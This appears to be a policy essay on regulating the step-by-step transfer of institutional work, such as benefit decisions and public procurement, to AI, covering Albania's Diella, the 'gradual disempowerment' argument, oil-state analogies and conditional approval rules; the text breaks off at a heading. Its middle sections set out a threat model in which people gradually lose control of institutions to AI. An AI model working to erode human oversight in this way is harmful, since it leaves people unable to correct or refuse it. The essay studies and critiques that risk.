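# Governing the Gradual Transfer of Institutional Functions to AI

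## What it means for AI to take over an institution's work

Institutional functions are the work that courts, benefits offices, clinics, schools and employers do for society. In a gradual transfer, AI systems take over this work from people step by step, usually starting well before they can do the whole job. Transfers range from a narrow prescription pilot in Utah to the United Arab Emirates' very broad plan for government services. People who argue about these transfers often disagree about what exactly AI has taken over, partly because everyday descriptions are vague. "AI now handles benefit claims" could describe a system that sorts the post or one that cuts off somebody's income.

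An institution is an organisation, or a connected set of organisations, with a settled role that other people rely on when making plans. Its function is the job it does for society, such as deciding benefit claims, judging disputes or prescribing medicine. The incumbent is whoever does that job now, whether a person, a profession or an office.

### Task, decision and office

When someone applies to a benefits office for housing support, a caseworker collects the applicant's payslips and lease, assesses the claim against the rules and, if it fails, signs the refusal. If the applicant appeals, an official, preferably not the same caseworker, has to respond.

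Collecting the documents is a task, a piece of work that ends in a product, in this case a complete file. Signing the refusal is a decision. Before the signature the claimant has a pending claim; after it she has no support and a deadline for appealing. An office is the standing position that carries the power to take such decisions and the duty to answer for them, and it outlives whoever holds it. (That is "office" as in "public office", not the building with the waiting room.)

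Assessment is hard to classify as a task because it involves a series of small decisions, such as whether a payslip is credible or whether a lodger counts as a partner. These may determine the result before the file reaches the person who signs it, even though the law treats the signing as the point of decision.

Decisions also take up little of the working day. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used a language model to break 19,281 tasks from a US occupational database into 99,157 subtasks and estimate how long each takes. In the 2026 revision, decision and judgment account for 6.1 percent of task time, compared with 38 percent for gathering and processing information. These are a model's estimates, not measured times, but the rough proportion is believable. An AI system could therefore take over a large part of an institution's working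 hours without making any formal decisions, or make the decisions and leave the staff about as busy as before.

### The degrees of transfer

Each piece of work can move to AI by degrees. For a refusal of housing support they look like this:

1. AI informs. The system calculates the claimant's income or flags a missing payslip, and the caseworker does the rest.
2. AI drafts. The system writes the assessment and the refusal letter. The caseworker changes what she disagrees with and sends the result as her own.
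3. AI decides subject to approval. The system produces a result for every claim, and no result takes effect until an official approves it.
4. AI decides subject to later audit. The refusal goes out at once, and officials check some of the cases afterwards.
5. AI decides alone. The refusal goes out and nobody looks at it again unless the claimant complains.

"Decides" means only that the system's output takes effect unless someone intervenes. The largest change comes when officials go from approving decisions beforehand to auditing them afterwards. A backlog of approvals leaves claims pending, which already harms someone who needs the money for rent, whereas a backlog of audits leaves wrong refusals in force.

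Approval is also the degree at which law and practice most easily diverge. Suppose a statute requires an official at a benefits office to decide every refusal, and she has 200 to get through in a seven-hour day. She has about two minutes for each, enough to read the letter but not the file. Legally, the AI drafts and she decides, but in practice the AI now decides subject to her approval, and on a bad day it decides almost alone. The statute hasn't been amended, and the office's archive looks the same as it did five years ago because a person still signs every letter.

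Dominski and Lee wrote a rule for another purpose that can be applied to such cases. They asked language models to rate which subtasks AI could complete independently. A subtask counts as completed by AI if a person gives the output only a brief quality check, but not if the person must substantially revise it. By that test, the two-minute refusals count as completed by AI, regardless of the statute. An accurate description of a transfer should therefore record how far each task has been transferred in law and how far in practice. Practice can also involve less AI than the law allows, as when the rules permit automatic refusals but a wary manager has her staff reopen every one.

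### Ability and authority

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes autonomy as a capability, meaning the knowledge and skill to decide soundly with little oversight, from autonomy as a right, meaning permission to allocate resources and carry out decisions independently. A system may have either without the other. The paper adds that whoever hands a decision to an AI agent implicitly accepts accountability for what the agent does. That principle is reasonable, but someone whose claim was wrongly refused would want it written into statute.

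Dominski and Lee prompted the rating models to identify where people keep an advantage over AI. One of the categories was "institutional authority", which covers cases in which the output counts only if a human stands behind it. A constraint is hard when law or regulation requires a human decision-maker or signatory, as when a physician signs a diagnosis, an engineer stamps structural plans or a judge issues a ruling. It is soft when no law requires a person but clients, patients or the public expect one, as with a teacher leading a class. In the benefits office, a rule that a named official must sign each refusal is a hard constraint, while the claimant's expectation that a person will listen to her appeal may be only a soft one.

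A legislature can remove a hard constraint quickly by voting to do so. A soft constraint may weaken as people get used to the AI, or it may last for decades, and nobody votes on it in either case. Hard constraints can also be satisfied without serving their purpose. A rule requiring a signature ensures that someone signs, but it does little to ensure that the signer reviews the decision.

These definitions are instructions to rating models, not findings, and they leak a little. The examples of soft constraints include an elected official casting a vote, although parliamentary rules normally leave no doubt about who may vote. A more serious problem is that the description of AI agents that the raters received lists, among the technology's limitations, that agents cannot replace tasks requiring a professional licence or legal authority. That is a fact about the law. No better model will remove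 it, and a new statute could remove it tomorrow with no better model at all. (Dominski and Lee do ask separately for a score that assumes away regulatory barriers, which helps.)

How much workers use AI is different from how much of their work it could do. Dominski and Lee measure the latter, which they call exposure, on a 100-point scale. Average exposure rises from about 12 for the machine learning that preceded chatbots to 45 for AI agents. Yet the scores for agents account for only about a third of the variation between occupations in how many workers report using generative AI. The increase in scores from chatbots to reasoning models accounts for 60 percent. Neither figure measures how much authority AI has, since a caseworker may consult a chatbot all day and still make every decision herself.

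### How much has AI replaced?

Yang and Zhai propose a single measure of how far AI has taken over a function. They call it the scope of replacement, and define it as the proportion of the function's essential tasks, including final decisions, that AI handles. They want legislatures and administrative bodies to set thresholds for it in essential institutions, partly because they fear that a profession that hands over too much work to AI will stop training people who could do it.

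Including final decisions improves on measures that look only at working time. The instructions for *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how far AI can do each occupation's tasks, base the label for a whole task on the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time. That makes sense for a study of jobs, but in the benefits office it would leave the signature on the refusal out of the record, because signing takes two minutes.

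A plain proportion still conceals a good deal. Here are two imaginary benefits offices with the same four tasks and invented times:

| Task | Minutes per claim | Benefits office A | Benefits office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | 40 | AI | Person |
| Assessing the claim | 40 | AI | Person |
| Signing the refusal | 2 | Person | AI |
| Answering the appeal | 18 | Person | AI |
| AI's share, by number of tasks | | 50% | 50% |
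| AI's share, by time | | 80% | 20% |

A and B are equally replaced by Yang and Zhai's measure, but measured by time, A has gone four times as far. A claimant might well say that B has gone further, since a machine both refuses her claim and answers her appeal. But in B a caseworker has already assessed the claim, and the machine may simply be issuing the caseworker's conclusion. In A the official signs an assessment that she did not make and has no time to redo. So it may be in A that AI decides the refusal, even though the final decision is counted as human. Which view is right depends on which step settles the outcome, and counting tasks can't identify that step.

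"Handles" is also ambiguous, since it could mean any of the five degrees of transfer. Yang and Zhai don't say which tasks are essential or how finely to divide them either, so an agency over its threshold could get back under it by splitting one task done by people into three. A legislature that wanted an effective threshold would do better to name the tasks and state the highest degree of transfer it allows for each.

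### Diella, the minister

Albania is an unusual test of these definitions because its government announced a transfer at cabinet level. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use the state's e-Albania portal, as a minister in charge of public procurement, the buying of goods and services from private firms. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), described the job as overseeing tenders and independently assessing each submission. Taken at face value, this description means that the AI makes decisions, but it doesn't specify whether a person must approve them.

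Diella, Albania's AI minister, never took over a ministerial office. DW reported in *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) that the decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among its members. Article 2 of the decree gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW adds that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril judged in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was "not really part of the government".

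Diella has the title "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", according to a page of the prime minister's office cited by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault in *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. But the Uruguayan newspaper El País reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for any decisions Diella might make. The question is fair even with Article 2 in place, because being responsible for a system's functioning does not obviously mean being responsible for a particular contract that goes to the wrong firm.

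In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Almost a year after the appointment, according to El País, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network still could not establish what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told its reporters that the project was still in development and that the technical specifications had only just been written. On 17 November 2026, Koha Jonë reported in *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk, prepare documentation and keep a virtual file on each business so that firms don't have to gather papers for every bid. The government's Media and Information Agency promises in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology will support every step of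 the process while people continue to make the decisions. In the terms used for the benefits office, AI would be informing and drafting.

Diella has a record in more routine work. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (24 Orë, 2026) describes a video message in which the avatar claims to have had more than 3 million interactions on e-Albania and helped issue over 160,000 documents, and presents procurement as a new task. These figures come from the government's own avatar, so they deserve some caution.

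Albania gave Diella the title of minister on a web page, but no ministerial office. People continued to judge tenders, which was the function the title implied. Software did take over part of a clerk's function, helping citizens get their documents, but Diella was already doing this on the portal before anyone called it a minister.

The procurement plan could still change that without another decree. If the risk analysis determines which bids an official examines closely and which she approves with little scrutiny, part of the decision will have moved to the system even though decision-making "stays human". Rama says that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, Albeu reported in *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That would be a real safeguard if they can see how the system ranked the risks. Much would also depend on who maintains the system. Prosecutors are investigating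 managers of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, over allegedly rigged tenders, although El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella's platform for them.

Diella was given a title before it did the work, but in most institutions the work comes first. An increasingly capable system with no formal authority works beside people who have the authority but less and less time to use it. Rule-makers for these institutions have to answer two questions. While AI can do only part of the work, what should the law require of the system and the people beside it? Once AI can do the work at least as well as the incumbent, which decisions should stay with people anyway? Evidence about performance helps a lot with the first question but only a little with the second. Both questions can arise at once, for example in a benefits office whose system is excellent on simple claims and unreliable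 on complicated ones.

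## The argument that gradual replacement weakens human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system followed its instructions. On this view, institutions treat people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them healthy, reasonably educated and more or less willing to cooperate. If AI does their work, the government has less reason to do this, even if nobody intended that result.

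The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them in line. People control them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If these systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
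4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Failures spread, because money buys political influence, policy shapes markets and culture shapes both.
6. If enough systems fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to stay alive.

Institutions' dependence on people is the least familiar part of this argument, since nobody has ever lived without it. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and pay for labour has taken around 60 percent of output for over a century. Shops stock coffee without anyone having to vote for it because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

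According to this argument, votes count for less once the state needs fewer human workers. If a government loses an election and refuses to leave, officials can stop carrying out its orders, workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money and soldiers can stay in barracks. The result holds because so many people can make it hard to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less visible way to lose control. Politicians who ask AI what to legislate, how to draft it and what the existing law means still cast the votes, but they make fewer of the choices behind them.

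The last step of the argument, from relative to absolute disempowerment, is a much stronger claim than the others. Kulveit and colleagues define relative disempowerment as a state in which people may be richer than today but have less say, and absolute disempowerment as one in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. They support the absolute version with scenarios, such as AI firms outbidding people for land and energy. A reader can find relative disempowerment quite likely and still doubt that it would lead to absolute disempowerment.

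### What a state needs people for

A government that lives on taxes from wages gains when its people are healthy, skilled and employed, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools and clinics. Kulveit and colleagues draw here on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for money, labour and soldiers pushed states to become more responsive. If AI comes to produce much of a country's output, and therefore much of its tax revenue, the government gains more from looking after data centres and the firms that own them.

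Schools also show a limit to this reasoning, because a state's dependence on its people gives them leverage but doesn't ensure that it treats them well. Agustina Paglayan's 2022 article "Education or Indoctrination?", which Kulveit and colleagues cite on public education, found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars and attributed this to a wish to teach obedience. Those governments did depend on their people, but they needed them to be compliant.

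Security forces restrain a government in two ways. Leaders can't do too much harm to the population their soldiers come from, because the army may overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. The Chinese leadership had him court-martialled and found other commanders. Refusal works when enough people join in, and a government with autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would need far fewer people to obey.

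In a benefits office the equivalent is discretion. Written rules reach the public through people who interpret them and who can hesitate. Suppose a minister tells the office to find pretexts for refusing claims from one ethnic minority. If caseworkers decide, he needs hundreds of people to go along. Some will refuse, some will work slowly and somebody will probably ring a newspaper. If an automated system decides, he needs whoever can change its settings. (Discretion also protects lazy and prejudiced caseworkers, and a claimant who has met one may well prefer the machine.)

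Kulveit and colleagues say AI appeals to governments partly because a well-controlled system doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or challenge orders out of conviction. Everyone benefits from honest administration, but officials who never object mainly benefit whoever gives the orders. A legislature could require the system to refuse unlawful instructions, and probably should, but that protection would depend on the few people able to rewrite the refusal rule.

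### The comparison with oil states

No state has yet run on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues turn to rentier states, which depend largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and much less on taxing their own people. They cite Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's 1987 volume on the Arab world. According to the theory, a government that doesn't tax its people needn't bargain with them and can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the social elite loyal.

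Political scientists disagree about the statistical evidence. Michael Ross, in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy, even after he accounted for income and other factors. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead, because weak institutions may leave a country both autocratic and dependent on oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for rising oil income to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that most of that history is the wrong test, because foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s. They argued that the harmful effect appears after governments took control of the industry.

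If they are right, the comparison is stronger, because the effect depends on the money reaching the government, and taxes on AI would reach it. But the effect is clearest where governments were already undemocratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one. The evidence gives some support to the claim that independent income keeps autocrats in power, but little reason to expect an established democracy to fall because its tax base changes.

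But Norway is an imperfect counterexample, because its government still collects substantial taxes from residents and relies on people to staff its police, courts and offices. Autocratic oil states also need soldiers. The AI scenario removes several kinds of dependence on people at once, which no oil state has done. Qatar may come closer, because foreigners do the great majority of the work there. Its citizens receive generous state support and cannot vote their government out. That resembles relative disempowerment, except that Qataris never had the power to remove their government.

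AI income would also differ from oil income. Oil states sell mostly abroad, whereas AI firms may sell largely to customers at home, who need incomes of their own. AI companies can also threaten to move, unlike oil wells, so a government that relies on a handful of them for revenue may have to give in to their demands. That would still be bad for citizens, but the mechanism is different from the rentier one, and the oil statistics don't measure it.

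### Why institutions would hand the work over

The six steps describe what follows if institutions come to need people less. To show that they will, Kulveit and colleagues point to incentives. Two insurers might each prefer that both keep experienced staff to check claims. But if one lets AI settle claims alone, it can charge less, and the other has to follow or lose customers, which leaves both in a position neither wanted. States face a version of this problem in military and economic rivalry. Employers have a further reason to choose software over a clerk, because they pay social contributions and meet workplace rules only for the clerk. Firms that expect the switch may also stop training people before it comes.

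This is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't measure the pressure. An insurer whose unsupervised system refuses valid claims will face lawsuits, and some customers will pay extra for a person. A benefits office has no competitors, because claimants can't take their business elsewhere. It is pushed towards AI by a backlog, a tight budget and perhaps a minister who wants his instructions followed. A legislature can address all of these, but it has little control over a foreign rival.

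The best-known case against a rapid handover is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting small effects. In slides of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as language models, from building products on it, such as an AI code editor. People then have to adopt the products and adapt to them. Each stage has its own delays, and a better model shortens only some of them. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he expects the change to take decades and says that people have "a lot of collective agency" in shaping it.

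Slow diffusion alone doesn't answer the disempowerment argument, because people could lose their influence over forty years without any sudden advance in AI. The essay's other claim, that people stay in control and that more and more of their work consists of directing and checking AI, answers it more directly. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this can last, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and competition rewards firms that check less. The official who signs 200 refusals a day is a small example that supports their view. But her employer chooses her workload and could cut it to forty a day, and a statute could require this.

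Narayanan and Kapoor have held their position through the advances of 2026. In May they used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to answer the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market. He cited average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. They agreed with him that AI carries risks of misuse, and noted that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because attackers can use AI without first reorganising a workplace.

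In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't" from June and "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" from August. The June title makes a much riskier claim because it also rules out future replacement.

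Thompson's figures count jobs, which makes them poor evidence about control. The official with 200 refusals still has her job, and her pay may have gone up. A country could hand over a great many decisions to AI without changing its unemployment rate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) observed that people's adoption of generative AI in their own lives looks unremarkable. That doesn't settle much, because gradual disempowerment would look unremarkable too, at least for the first few decades.

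### Short-sighted policy

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, structural risks, might lead even an institution without competitors to cede control to AI. Sahoo assumes a world that already has AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and in which AI systems steer institutions towards whatever attracts most attention. Under constant pressure to react, institutions skip human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive. People who no longer deliberate lose the skill and standing to challenge the AI, which makes it sensible to delegate still more.

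Sahoo puts this into an equation, in which *C* is people's capacity to contest the AI's recommendations in year *t*:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − δ*D*ₜ − α*U*ₜ)

*D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 in a year when people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If an institution delegates everything and nobody exercises any judgement, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, to about 39 percent of its original level after five years. At these settings the model reaches a point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Lower settings move that point to 40 to 50 years, and higher ones to 8 to 12.

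The dates therefore depend heavily on the chosen parameters. A more serious problem is that the expression in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or hold steady but never rise. The equation leaves out hiring and retraining, so it could hardly have led to any conclusion other than Sahoo's, that recovery becomes infeasible. A check against US budgets doesn't strengthen the case. Sahoo gives $150 billion of spending on prevention in 2007 as about 86 percent of the federal total, but that total was about $2.7 trillion, so the percentage is too high by a factor of more than fifteen.

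A weaker version of the idea holds without the equation or AGI. For example, a benefits office with a backlog might move its experienced staff from checking the system's decisions to clearing the queue. A year later, fewer people there would be able to tell when the system was wrong, so managers would rely on it more. This could happen even if the office had no rival and the minister meant well. Sahoo calls short-sightedness the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment, but doesn't weigh it against competition or governments' wish for obedient staff, so the ranking is unsupported.

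### Would people fight back?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even when one part of society corrects a failure in another, the correction can move the problem elsewhere. If people lose most of their wages to AI, for instance, the government could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. People would be able to eat, but they would depend on a government that used to depend on their taxes, which would give it leverage over them. The firms that gain from automation could also spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

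In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats people as mostly passive. He argues that its feedback always makes matters worse, although industrial societies have a long record of resisting. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and US screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single "global and permanent" loss of human control less likely. The expectation of very powerful AI could provoke upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

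The charge of passivity is only partly fair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people may notice the trend and still fail to coordinate, and countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't.

Their premise about dependence also supports a better reply than any they give. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the screenwriters won terms on AI while the studios still had no good substitute for them. If resistance draws its strength from being needed, it will weaken once people are replaced. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest erupts. The second point is a large concession, because after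 thirty years of automation the police force facing an uprising might have few human officers left who could change sides.

History doesn't settle the point. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that earlier upheavals, including industrialisation and nuclear weapons, eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. That is true, but people staffed all of those institutions, and factory workers won reforms partly by withholding their labour. Jedlička is right that societies have corrected course before, but they have done so only while they depended on people's work.

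### Regulating on the weaker premises

Even if the catastrophe never comes, failures stay within one sector and diffusion takes decades, the people inside an institution may still restrain it, and replacing them may remove some of that restraint. That is enough to change what a regulator should look for. An accuracy trial compares the system's benefit refusals with the caseworkers'. It won't reveal that the caseworkers would have resisted an unlawful instruction, because nobody issues one during a trial. The regulator has to identify such checks separately and replace them before the staff leave. In the benefits office, that could mean publishing every change to the system's rules and giving an outside body the power to suspend it. Police forces and tax offices need such substitutes more than a transcription service does.

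Narayanan and Kapoor need not object to rules like these. Their May essay calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who aren't responsible for them and bypasses normal lawmaking. A statute on how a benefits office may use AI binds the office itself and goes through parliament. By their standard it still needs a stronger justification because it is precautionary, but publishing rule changes takes little effort. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms, which the reviewer says include labour displacement.

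Justifying a limit on the total work a society hands to AI would require more of the argument to be true, and regulators would need a way to measure that total. Such a limit would also be harder to enforce. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. So even a legislator who shares their fears has reason to start with narrow rules for the few functions, such as policing and income support, where a government most needs someone who can refuse.

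## Rules for AI that cannot yet replace the people doing the work

A legislature that wants narrow rules for AI in policing or income support still has to decide when to write them. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time the bad social effects are obvious, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

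Control over a technology weakens over time, partly because people rearrange their lives around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that new groups form with an interest in keeping it.

Suppose a benefits office installs a system that assesses wage earners well and self-employed people badly. In the first year the office could drop the system by cancelling one contract, but there are too few appeals to show who is losing out. After five years there are enough appeals to show the pattern, but the office has redesigned its forms to suit the system and let half its assessors go. The supplier will oppose a change, as will the finance ministry that banked the savings and the wage earners who like same-day answers.

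Collingridge's account needs one amendment for AI that does part of a job, because some knowledge disappears with time. The best time to collect evidence is while the AI still does only part of the job, and does it badly, because the office can have both caseworkers and the system decide the same claim and compare the results. Once the caseworkers have left, nobody can measure how well they would have done.

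### Early, late or on a condition

Acting early costs little, because a supplier that is still designing a system can easily make it log every decision. Adding logs to software that already runs a national service may be very expensive. Early rules also protect claimants while the regulator is still learning.

But a legislature that acts early has to guess how AI will be used. A 2023 statute about chatbots that draft letters would have done little to regulate agents that open the file and send the letter themselves. It might also have banned something harmless, leaving claimants to wait nine weeks for a caseworker. Those who would rather wait to legislate can add that general law applies in the meantime, so a refusal based on race is unlawful whether a person or a program produced it.

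Some rules make sense however capable next year's AI models turn out to be. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changing what AI can do, or who can get it, from adapting society so that a given capability does less harm. Society can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the consequences. A benefits office could deny the AI system any power to stop existing payments (avoidance), keep paying claimants until their appeals are over (defence) and compensate people for rent arrears caused by a wrong refusal (remedy).

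Bernardi and colleagues also give an example that makes Collingridge's dilemma look less hopeless. British pedestrian deaths rose as cars spread and later fell, partly because of speed limits and road-safety campaigns. These measures worked even though they came late, after a great many people had died.

A third option is to set now the test that the system must pass before it gets permission to act alone. A statute might let the system issue routine refusals without prior approval once an outside auditor has checked 3,000 of them and found errors in fewer than 2 percent. The permission would lapse if a later audit found errors in more than 3 percent. The legislature then doesn't have to guess when AI will be good enough, and it can settle who must prove what while no one yet has savings from automation to protect.

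Conditional rules have weaknesses. Suppliers will tune their systems to the test, so a badly chosen test does lasting damage. The threat to withdraw permission is also not credible if no one is left to take the work back. A conditional rule still seems better than a ban or unrestricted use for decisions where an auditor can identify errors. It is much less useful for decisions like sentencing, where two good judges may disagree and nobody can say which is wrong.

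### Four kinds of inability

A condition has to specify what the system can't yet do, and "not yet able" can mean four things:

- **Lacking the skill.** The system fails even on its best attempt. A chatbot can't visit a flat to see whether two people live there as a couple.
- **Lacking reliability.** The system can do the task but doesn't manage it every time. It reads one payslip correctly and misreads the next, which looks much the same.
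- **Failing on rare cases.** The system handles common claims well and gets an unusual kind wrong again and again, such as those of a fisherman who is paid a share of the catch.
- **Lacking authority.** The law requires an official to decide, however good the system is.

If the system lacks a skill, the office keeps a person on the task. If its work is unreliable, someone needs to check it, and random samples will show how often it goes wrong. Random samples are a poor way to find rare failures, because a sample of 200 files may include only one fisherman's claim, so the auditor also has to look for unusual claims deliberately. If the system lacks legal authority, only a change in the law can grant it.

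Demonstrations encourage people to confuse skill with reliability, since one success proves the skill. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the difference with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated rate of success. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, the horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 percent success but only about 3 hours at 80 percent. (METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.)

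An institution would usually want a success rate far above 80 percent. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, and a curve through those two figures reaches 99 percent success at tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolation is crude because the first figure is only a lower bound and a few faulty test tasks could distort that end of the curve. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, where an agent can run its program, watch it fail and try again. A person whose benefits are stopped by mistake can't fix the error so quickly. The gap between the two horizons is a reason to ask suppliers how often a model succeeds at the tasks they advertise.

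### Why a better average isn't enough

An AI can have a low average error rate and still fail often on rare cases. In a hypothetical benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a year, 5 percent of claims are exceptional. Caseworkers make errors on 4 percent of routine claims and 10 percent of exceptional ones, while the AI makes errors on 1 percent of routine claims and 40 percent of exceptional ones.

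| Who decides | Errors on 9,500 routine claims | Errors on 500 exceptional claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 380 | 50 | 430 |
| AI decides everything | 95 | 200 | 295 |
| AI decides routine claims, people decide exceptional ones | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| The same division, but the office recognises only 60% of exceptional claims | 95 | 110 | 205 |

Dividing the work between caseworkers and AI would produce fewer errors than giving it all to either. A minister who replaced every caseworker with AI could truthfully announce that errors had fallen by almost a third, but dividing the work would leave only half as many errors as full replacement.

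That arrangement depends on the office recognising exceptional claims. In the last row, people receive 300 of them and make 30 errors, while the AI decides the other 200 as if they were routine and makes 80 errors. Each further 10 percent of exceptional claims that the office misses adds 15 errors. The AI may fail to recognise these claims for the same reason it decides them wrongly. If it doesn't detect what is odd about the fisherman's income, it won't flag his claim. An auditor should therefore test the sorting separately from the decisions.

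The average also doesn't show who bears the errors. If AI decides everything, a routine claimant's risk of a wrong decision falls from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100, while an exceptional claimant's rises from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10. Routine claimants get 285 fewer wrong decisions and exceptional claimants get 150 more. Someone who counts total errors will still prefer the AI, and keeping the caseworkers would also harm some claimants. But if the exceptional claimants are mostly disabled people, a court might call the change discrimination even though total errors fall. It also matters whether a typical error delays a payment or leads to an eviction.

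The average also changes with the mix of claims. At these error rates, the AI makes fewer errors than the caseworkers only while exceptional claims are below about 9 percent of the total. A recession that pushed many people into irregular work could raise the share above that level, even if the software stayed the same. A permission based on overall accuracy in a good year would then rely on an outdated comparison. Separate limits for routine and exceptional claims would be safer.

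### Compared with whom?

The table uses the average caseworker as the comparator, the standard against which the office judges the AI. If an agency overworks its staff for three years, their error rate will rise, and its new AI system will look better every year without improving.

Comparing the AI with the best incumbent sets a stricter standard. If one caseworker errs on 2 percent of all claims, she does better than the AI, which errs on 2.95 percent. But she can't decide 10,000 claims herself, so the comparison makes sense only if the office could find or train more people like her. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a middle course. It calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones.

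Some suppliers claim, without testing, that their AI performs as well as human workers. DoNotPay, a US company, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. In 2025 the agency finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000.

For many people, the realistic alternative to AI is no service. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. For a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer, it is more useful to compare a chatbot with no help than with a good lawyer.

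This is a strong argument for letting her use it, but it still needs evidence that the system is better than no help. Bad advice may lead a tenant to miss a hearing where she might otherwise have turned up and asked for more time. The lack of service may also result from a budget that a legislature could increase. A system approved for people without a lawyer can soon replace the lawyers of people who had one, for whom the comparison with no help was never valid. A regulator could prevent that by limiting the approval to the first group, or by requiring new evidence before a legal aid office uses the system to cut staff.

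### Licences and incomes

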